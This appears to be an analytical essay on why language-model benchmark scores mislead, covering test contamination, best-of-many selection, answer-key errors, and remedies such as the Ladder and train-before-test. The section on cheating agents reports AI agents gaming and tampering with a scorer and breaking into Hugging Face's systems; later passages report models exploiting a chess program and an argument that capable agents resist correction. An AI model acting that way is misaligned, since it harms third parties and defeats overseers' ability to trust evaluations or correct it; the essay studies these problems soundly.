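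A newer comparison, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), found larger drops in much stronger models. It tested models on 89 programming tasks and a modified version of each, with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

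The same doubt applies to experiments that reword questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and replaced direct wording with indirect references. The accuracy of six older models fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The drop could mean that the models had memorised the original questions, or that the new wording was harder to follow.

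### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also contains more direct evidence, from four public base models (models trained to continue text but not to act as assistants). The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

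The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions. HumanEval, in the table, is a programming benchmark.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
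| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from first place to last. This adjustment is too harsh because it marks a leaked question wrong even if the model could have solved it unaided. On GSM8K, the model's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. It reproduced 80.1% of the problems, so the 17.2% comes entirely from the remaining 19.9%, of which it solved about 86%. That figure may be too generous, since the model could have trained on those problems as well without being able to recite them word for word. The leak is hard to dispute, but the model's true position among the four is uncertain.

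The tests that check an agent's work can also leak. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents that use the command line, is to harmonise a tune for four voices in the style of Bach. Hidden tests check that each voice stays within a range that the instructions don't mention. When the researchers had Kimi-K3.1-Pro list its instructions, it included all four ranges. An automatic judge found that the model stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

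A model might guess some of these rules, since choirs have conventional ranges. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept applying the rule.

Training data can also contain a test question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a benchmark question. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, the set of simple programming problems that Zhang used to study weak tests. They also found at least one for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers' usual filters look mainly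 for matching text, and none removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Such duplicates occur naturally at about this rate. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the training data. In a related experiment with more duplicates, accuracy rose by about 20 points on MuSR but stayed flat on a separate set of detective puzzles. The lack of transfer is weak evidence, because the model's accuracy on the detective puzzles was already close to chance.

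These results show a gap in the GSM1k method. Testing on new questions of the same kind can expose memorised answers. But if training on some questions improves answers to others of exactly that kind and does little for related tasks, the improvement will still look genuine on the new set.

### Practising for the test

A developer can produce a narrow skill without any leak by training a model on material that resembles the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and question-answering material early in training. For the same amount of computing, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

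The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on multiple-choice questions for MMLU and on mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, which reduced the newer models' lead to about half a point on each benchmark, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Memorised answers probably do not explain the original lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no advantage on either benchmark when scored this way, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. The newer models had mostly become better at handling the multiple-choice format.

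Whether this is a false gain depends on the goal. Someone who wants to know how much a model has learned about law or chemistry should not care how well it handles the multiple-choice format. But practice on mathematics problems can make a model better at mathematics, and people who use the newer model as released will benefit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as malpractice.

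Benchmark scores are more misleading when developers use them to decide which methods of building a model work best. The Qwen 1.5 family scored far higher than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same amount of training compute, but after all three received equal training on the type of task being tested, none was ahead. With the same adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in scores at a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

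### Publishing the best of 25

A developer can inflate a score without any special training. Suppose a company has 25 versions of a model, all able to answer 80% of questions, and publishes the highest score that any of them achieves on a 500-question benchmark. The largest of 25 draws from a bell curve is 1.97 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the published score will be about

1.97 × 1.8 ≈ 3.5 points

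too high, if each version's luck is independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the inflation is 3.5 × √0.5, or about 2.5 points. The whole gain is false because the versions do not differ in quality.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. It let companies test several versions of a model privately and then publish a rating only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

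To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 25 equally good versions would, on average, be rated about 21 points too high.

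LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a smaller inflation of about 11 points, after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible, because ratings become more precise as votes accumulate. The largest of 50 draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so an inflation of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. LMArena adds that the inflation disappears after release, as new users vote. This is right if the later votes eventually outnumber those used in selection, but the first published rating, which attracts the most attention, may still be too high.

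LMArena also points out that the two ratings for the identical model were within the margin of error. That is true, but picking the best of many tests raises a score because ratings vary within that margin. LMArena has a stronger objection to Singh and colleagues' simulations, which is that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose themselves. They put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

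When the versions really differ, choosing between them can also improve the model that people get. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1097 and 1059. The difference is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably not all luck. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from the site did not address the hidden results. If a company can test dozens of versions and keep the other ratings private, outsiders can't tell how many it tried to get the published one.

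Private testing also gives companies more user questions that they can train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it cannot show how human voters would judge the model. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which is the usual problem with choosing a proxy by its past correlation with the goal.

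### What the questions measure

Even a model with no unfair advantage may face a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. The degree to which a test measures what its makers intend is its construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts in machine learning and language processing judged them. Their main counts were:

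- 78.2% of the articles defined the ability they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of these definitions were open to dispute. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

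Statistical tests would show how much of a difference between models might be due to sampling noise. The other weaknesses would remain even on a benchmark with a million questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

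The counts are approximate because most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An article that gives no evidence of validity may also still describe a good benchmark.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some scores are too low because the benchmark's answer key contains errors. Suppose that 4% of the key is wrong, and that a model's own errors are unrelated to the key's. A model that is right half the time scores about 48%, and only about one in 26 of its answers marked wrong is actually correct. A model that is right 98% of the time scores about 94%, and two-thirds of its answers marked wrong are actually correct.

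As models improve, their scores therefore depend more on errors in the answer key. Because of those errors, a model that was always right would score 96% on this benchmark, so a score of 99% would suggest that a model had seen the key.

Even simple questions need careful checking. When Zhang and colleagues made GSM1k, reviewers looked at each new problem, and then other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems passed these stages. Some of the rest may have had correct intended answers but failed for other reasons, such as a slip by the second solver. The same check would be much harder on questions that only a few experts can answer.

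### Agents that cheat

An agent that can act on a computer may also find ways to score without doing the task. The news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five sometimes tried to cheat. Their rates of attempted cheating were between 8% and 14%, which the institute considers a lower bound.

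In July 2026, this kind of behaviour led agents that OpenAI was testing to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each task requires an agent to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

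METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. Within four hours, the agents had developed a general way to obtain the hidden answers without doing the tasks. But some had read about the benchmark online and reasoned that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, so they worked for days on ways to make such answers pass. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

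According to their written reasoning, the agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some joined to look for solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but it also says that many agents kept going after they had the correct answer because they were concerned about the scorer.

By OpenAI's account, the further effort produced "no improvement on evaluation score". The scorer OpenAI actually used did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the answers most agents already had would have been enough.

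Pursuing a benchmark score was therefore a main cause of the attack. OpenAI also says that earlier training had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed, and that the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

The attack resembles the examples in which a proxy leaves something out, because the score did not reflect damage to other people's computers. It does not fit the noise model, since the agents would have had the same reason to cheat if the scorer had no random error. It does not quite fit the definition of overoptimisation either, because the score did not rise while the harm was being done.

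### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

A benchmark score can be inflated even while the underlying ability is growing. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models with more compute still scored higher after all models had the same practice, and the relationship between compute and score became more regular. All the models in the GSM1k study, including those with the most inflated scores, could solve problems outside their training data. The attack on Hugging Face is also evidence of ability, because the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in systems that nobody had designed as a test.

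The benchmark record therefore gives little support to the strong form of the futility thesis, which holds that more optimisation produces no more of the goal. The comparisons show a gap between score and ability, and sometimes a large part of a score gain reflects no gain in ability, but none of them shows that general ability fell as scores rose. They are also poor evidence that pursuing benchmarks caused the real improvement, because developers were adding computing power and data at the same time.

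Inflation affects rankings only when it differs between models. If every score is five points too high, the order is still correct. But if two models have true abilities of 82% and 80%, and their scores are inflated by one and five points respectively, they score 83% and 85%, and the weaker model ranks first. If the stronger model's true lead had been 15 points, the same errors would not have changed the order.

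Kimi-K3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both scored lower on the modified programming tasks than on the originals, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro stayed ahead, with its lead narrowing from 8.0 points to 5.5. By contrast, Qwen 1.5's lead over Llama 2 and Pythia disappeared once all three had the same practice.

Small leads have become common among the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to distinguish the models well. On such a benchmark, a few leaked questions or a lucky choice of version could decide first place.

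Combining many benchmarks has the same benefits and limits as averaging several judges. It can't remove an error that all the tests share, such as scores inflated by practice on exam-style questions. Two models can also reach the same average with different strengths, so a combined score is weak evidence about which would do a particular job better.

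## Remedies tried on benchmarks

Benchmark organisers can limit the scores they publish, keep questions secret or replace them, give every model the same practice, or draw weaker conclusions from the results. These remedies address different errors, and only some improve the measurement itself.

### Publishing fewer scores

Even if the answers are secret, a developer can learn about them by submitting many entries and looking at the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test made up of yes-or-no questions:

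1. Submit several hundred sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of those sets gave.

Each set of answers the developer keeps matches the answer key slightly better than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On a test of 4,000 questions, 500 submissions raise the score to about 58%. The developer has learned nothing about the subject and would still get 50% on new questions.

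Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the old one by a set margin. It uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as one percentage point.
2. For each submission, a program measures the error rate on the hidden questions.
3. If this rate is more than η below the published one, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it. The first submission always gets a score.
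4. Otherwise, the program shows the old score again.

Here is an invented run with a margin of one point:

| Submission | Measured error rate | Needed for a new score | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | Any rate | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | Below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | Below 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.2% | Below 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 26.6% | Below 28% | 27% |

The developer never finds out that submissions 2 and 4 did slightly better than the published score, and the attack relies on knowing about such small, lucky differences.

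Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point, between the published error rate and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, k submissions and n questions, the Ladder very probably keeps this error below a constant multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

When the organiser publishes exact scores, the attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the error. On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 500 submissions to 2,000 raises the Ladder's limit on the error by only about 3%. The proof relies on how little competitors learn from the Ladder. With a margin of one point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, so the competition can unfold in relatively few ways, and a standard bound on chance error can cover all of them.

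The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions, 500 submissions and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's formula ensures with 95% confidence only that the published score is within about 22 points of the true score. With a million questions, the margin of error is about 3.5 points.

Their simulation is more encouraging. They attacked a leaderboard that was based on 4,000 questions and used a version of the Ladder that sets its margin from how much two submissions differ question by question. The error was no larger than the luckiest of the random submissions would have produced by chance, which is about 2.4 points for 500 submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on judging the quality of photographs, and the final rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no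 harm, but not that it was needed.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later added randomness to the method, so that halving the limit on the error takes about 5.7 times as many questions instead of 8. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. A company that tests 27 versions of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, would therefore have to count as one participant.

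The Ladder addresses the false gain that comes from repeatedly selecting on the same questions by giving developers less feedback, which limits how hard they can optimise against the test. The questions and their noise stay the same, so it is not better measurement. It can't help when the questions have leaked, or when developers can download a benchmark with its answers and score their own models as often as they like. Blum and Hardt also leave open whether it would lead participants to build better models.

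### Secret and new questions

Contamination needs a different remedy, such as keeping the questions private or writing new ones that no model has seen. This is better measurement, though not in the sense of Litowitz and colleagues, because it removes a systematic error without reducing sampling noise.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested models released before 2025 on documents from 2025, so the material was new to every model. They collected 3,366 documents from Wikipedia, 6,001 from the question site StackExchange and 44,384 scientific papers. For each collection, they ranked the models by how well each model predicted its text. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The three rankings agreed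 well, with an average τ of 0.76, which means that two rankings ordered 88% of pairs the same way on average.

The rankings agreed much less with those from 24 ordinary benchmarks, with an average τ of 0.48. New text is easy to collect, but most people want a model for tasks other than predicting it. It also doesn't stay new, since later models can train on it.

Private questions can stay useful for longer than public ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports results on a private set of questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. GPT-5 mini scored 19% on this set and 78% on a public mock-competition benchmark. FrontierMath is much harder, so the gap doesn't show whether the public score was inflated. To check, the organiser would need private questions that closely match the public ones.

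A secret benchmark may also stop being secret the first time it is used. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers should treat test data as leaked once they share it online or send it to a model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer then has the questions. The paper therefore recommends replacing fixed benchmarks with repeatable procedures for producing new ones, even though this makes individual results harder to reproduce.

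Both approaches have drawbacks. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a private answer key, judge whether the questions suit their purpose, or check that no company saw the questions early, so they have to trust the organiser.

New questions also make scores hard to compare over time. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, the same models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. A model that scores 75% on this year's questions may therefore be better than one that scored 80% on last year's. The organiser can retest the old models, but only while they are still available.

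Small sets of questions make this worse. If an organiser writes 100 new questions a month, each monthly score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between its scores in two months has a standard error of 5.7 points, even if both sets are equally hard.

Some organisers write new questions to defeat current models, so that the benchmark gets harder as models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds of new questions.

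### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that giving every model the same training before a test can correct for earlier practice on similar material, which new questions don't do. Zhang and colleagues call this approach "train-before-test" and tried it with 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, producing 1,464 trained models, and then ranked the models on every benchmark.

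The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

This is good evidence that unequal practice caused much of the original disagreement. It is weaker evidence that the new rankings are right, since 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, could agree and still miss something important. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs were easy to rank. The researchers left out six benchmarks on which the extra training gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Leaving these out may have raised the agreement.

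Base models' rankings by how well they predicted the 2025 texts before any extra training agreed closely with their benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that the extra training did not simply create the agreement. The average τ was only 0.51 for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

The choice of practice material can greatly affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

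Their alternative needs no separate training set:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times and gets a reward whenever it agrees with its own most common answer.

Changing the question in step 1 moved accuracy by less than one point. Step 2 trains the model on the test questions, as in the problem the method is meant to solve, but never shows it the correct answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions, accuracy was almost the same on the other half.

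Wang and Heckel applied the method to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published figures, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After all the models had the same practice, the gap nearly vanished. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But step 2 resembles the training that some of the improved versions had received, so the original model may have caught up by learning to reason better. One version trained on a stronger model's answers kept its lead, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

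Train-before-test changes the models and leaves the questions as they are. It measures what Zhang and colleagues call potential, which matters to someone who plans to train a model further. The ordinary score is the relevant one for someone who will use the model as released, and the researchers don't propose to replace it. The method is hardest to use on the models whose small leads attract the most attention, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models.

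### Comparing ranks instead of levels

People can also keep the flawed scores but rely on them for less, such as ranking models rather than estimating their accuracy. Accuracy fell on the new ImageNet test images, but the order of the models stayed almost the same.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the Ladder and train-before-test, describes a harder check in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for his institute. Researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

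However, all the ImageNot models had the same training data. Language models don't, and their rankings carry over poorly from one benchmark to another, with an average τ of 0.52. Ranking models removes an error that they all share, but not one that favours some of them. It is a more careful reading of the same measurement, and it works for language models only if their preparation is roughly equal.

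Combining rankings from several benchmarks creates another problem, because adding weaker models can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two benchmarks and loses to it on a third, so A has the better average place, 1.33 against 1.67. The organiser then adds two weaker models, which come third and fourth on the first two benchmarks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average place worsens to 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt notes that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to such irrelevant additions.

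### Pooling many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores instead of places. It currently uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI fits this formula to all the available scores at once:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4 show the effect of α:

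| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Pooling several benchmarks averages out errors peculiar to each test, which is better measurement in the usual sense. It also allows comparisons after one benchmark has become too easy, because the harder ones still show differences.

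*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The estimated capabilities accounted for 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the logarithm of the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little for broad comparisons. The index in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a different set of benchmarks, and its correlation with Epoch's index was 0.95 across 118 model versions.

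Two indices can agree because both contain the same error, just as several judges can. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which leads its index to overestimate some models. Developers may also report only their best results. Epoch reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it has no similar remedy for developers optimising for benchmarks.

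If practice raised one company's model from 50% to 55% on every benchmark, then by this formula the model's index would rise by 2.5 points if the benchmarks resemble WeirdML and by about 1 point if they resemble ARC-AGI. Adding more such benchmarks wouldn't reduce the gain. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the false gain equals one or two months of progress. That hardly matters for a trend over several years, unless practice has also been growing steadily, but it could decide which of two close rivals ranks first.

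Pooling benchmarks also can't make up for what they leave out. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only a small part of economically useful work. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on one that used images, but the index doesn't show these differences. The weights are also partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence.

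### Hardt's case for benchmarks

Hardt accepts nearly all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that competition leads researchers to overfit and that scores give a distorted picture of ability. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, describes him as thinking benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the science he thinks they need.

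Hardt notes that statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet and competed over them for years. By the statisticians' reasoning, the results should have become worthless, yet ImageNet guided real improvements for nearly a decade. Model rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images used in more than 15,000 papers, also largely agreed with those on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not their scores. Blum and Hardt partly explain why reusing a test did so little damage. Researchers who act only on clear improvements over their previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder.

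Hardt thinks giving language models equal practice before a test can repair much of the damage to their rankings. He is less hopeful about tests in which one model judges another. If the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

Researchers pursued these scores hard for years, and the models that rose in the rankings also did better on other data. This is evidence against the idea that pursuing an imperfect score is futile, though, as with language models, it doesn't prove that benchmarks caused the progress.

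Koyejo raises the most serious difficulty for Hardt's position. He agrees that a benchmark can show which of two models is better, but denies that this makes it evidence enough that a model is fit for use. Suppose three medical models make a dangerous mistake in 1%, 2% and 3% of cases, and another three in 0.001%, 0.002% and 0.003%. The ranking within each set is perfectly reliable, but a hospital might reasonably reject all of the first three and accept any of the others. To decide, the hospital needs to know how often each model makes the mistake, and Hardt agrees that this part of a benchmark result doesn't carry over to new data.

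A developer who follows a misleading ranking usually wastes some time and computing power, but when an organisation releases an unfit system because of a misleading score, the people harmed usually had no part in the decision. Koyejo thinks regulators are in the hardest position, because they often can't try a system privately before deciding, and companies will optimise for whatever threshold the rules set. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure and justify the claim that their test measures it. That would bring a benchmark closer to a certificate, but Koyejo says nobody yet has a general way to certify systems that people can use for almost anything.

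## Arguments over whether the problem is structural or one of engineering

Benchmark organisers can repair many faults, but developers keep finding new ways to raise their scores. To some people this shows that Goodhart's law is structural, while others see a series of separate problems that good engineering can solve. Part of the disagreement is over the word "structural", which people use for at least three claims:

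- Nobody can avoid the effect while the quality of measurement stays the same. A method that got more of the goal out of the same scores would count against this. (To refute the weaker version, that some false gain always remains, the method would have to remove all of it.)
- Nobody can avoid it with any finite metric. A single metric that a system could pursue to the limit without harming anything people care about would count against this.
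- The incentives of the people who build AI systems and report on them produce it. If proxies failed just as badly where nobody profited from a high score, this claim would be wrong.

Litowitz and colleagues move between arguments about fixed quality and about finite metrics. Their claim about fixed quality is that the false share of the gain is "set by the proxy, not by the optimizer". This fails even in their own model, where trying more varied programmes raises the genuine share with the same test. A few lines later they turn to finite metrics and conclude that people will always need to exercise judgement outside the automated loop. In one of their examples, an AI system optimises medical diagnoses against patients' satisfaction scores. A less noisy survey would not help much, because patients can be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis.

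The recorded result of a chess game is a perfect metric for a player who just wants to win, but only while there is no way to win except by legal moves. Chess is therefore only an apparent counterexample to the claim about finite metrics. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites an experiment in which developers' best reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had to beat a chess program. Once they inferred that it was too strong for them, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

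Whether a finite metric is good enough depends partly on what the system can do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this more precise by correcting Skalse and colleagues' theorem that a finite list of policies always has some useful, unhackable proxy besides the goal's own ranking. The corrected theorem adds the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot can only clean the attic never, every second day or every day. Any reward then rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat across these three policies, so a useful, unhackable proxy has to rank them exactly as the goal does. The paper proves a similar impossibility result for learned world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions, but its theory has no matching guarantee for finite lists.

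Volkswagen illustrates the claim about incentives. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) recount in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that the company's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. More precise instruments would have given the same misleading result. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the gold score also fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where no company had anything to gain from the proxy.

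### The comparison with Heisenberg

Litowitz and colleagues' case for "structural" leans on an analogy with physics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle states that

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

where Δx is the uncertainty in a particle's position, Δp is the uncertainty in its momentum, and ħ is a constant of nature. At this limit, halving one uncertainty doubles the other.

Nothing similar happens in their model of Goodhart's law, as they concede: "Heisenberg constrains a product; Goodhart constrains a ratio." If ρ² is 0.8, each point of genuine gain comes with a quarter of a point of false gain, so the district never has to give up any learning to raise its score.

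They argue that the analogy still holds in one respect, which is that a property of the measuring apparatus sets an irreducible distortion in both cases. This property is ħ in physics and the noise variance σε² in their model. But ħ is not a property of any apparatus, and they themselves write that the uncertainty principle comes from the nature of quantum states. No instrument can reduce ħ, whereas a district can reduce σε² by testing each programme in more classes, so the comparison makes noise look more permanent than it is.

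They also rely on a popular picture of the principle, in which the light used to find a particle knocks it off course. Their model contains no such disturbance. Trying a thousand programmes changes which one the district picks, but not the true effect or the error of any of them. Disturbance does occur when other people react to a measure. Litowitz and colleagues quote the trader Bruce Kovner, who said that a price pattern gives more false signals the more speculators watch it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* mentions recommendation systems that change their users' behaviour, and so change the data they learn from. These cases fit the picture fairly well, but the equation m = θ + ε with independent noise doesn't cover them.

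### A limit on optimisation in general

*Take Goodhart Seriously*, by Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David, appeared in October 2025 and makes a more ambitious case. It argues for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems, in five steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The model has limited capacity, the data are only a sample, and training stops before it finds the best possible settings.
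2. The objective is itself a proxy, because people's preferences are vague, depend on context and are often inconsistent.
3. According to the theorems on heavy tails, optimising a proxy can ruin the goal if large errors are common enough. Nobody can work out how common they are without a formula for the goal, so nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.
4. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help an agent with almost any aim. A capable agent with the wrong aim would therefore tend to resist correction, and people might lose control of it for good.
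5. Developers should therefore stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

The paper states that the theorems in step 3 cover only particular distributions. It still describes a harmful outcome as "a plausible default", because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy does not constrain.

Step 1 partly weakens the argument, because training that doesn't fully maximise the proxy applies less pressure than the theorems consider. The paper names early stopping, which is also the remedy in step 5, as one reason why training falls short. The other imperfections are less helpful. For example, a model trained on a limited sample of photographs may learn to recognise insects by the leaves behind them.

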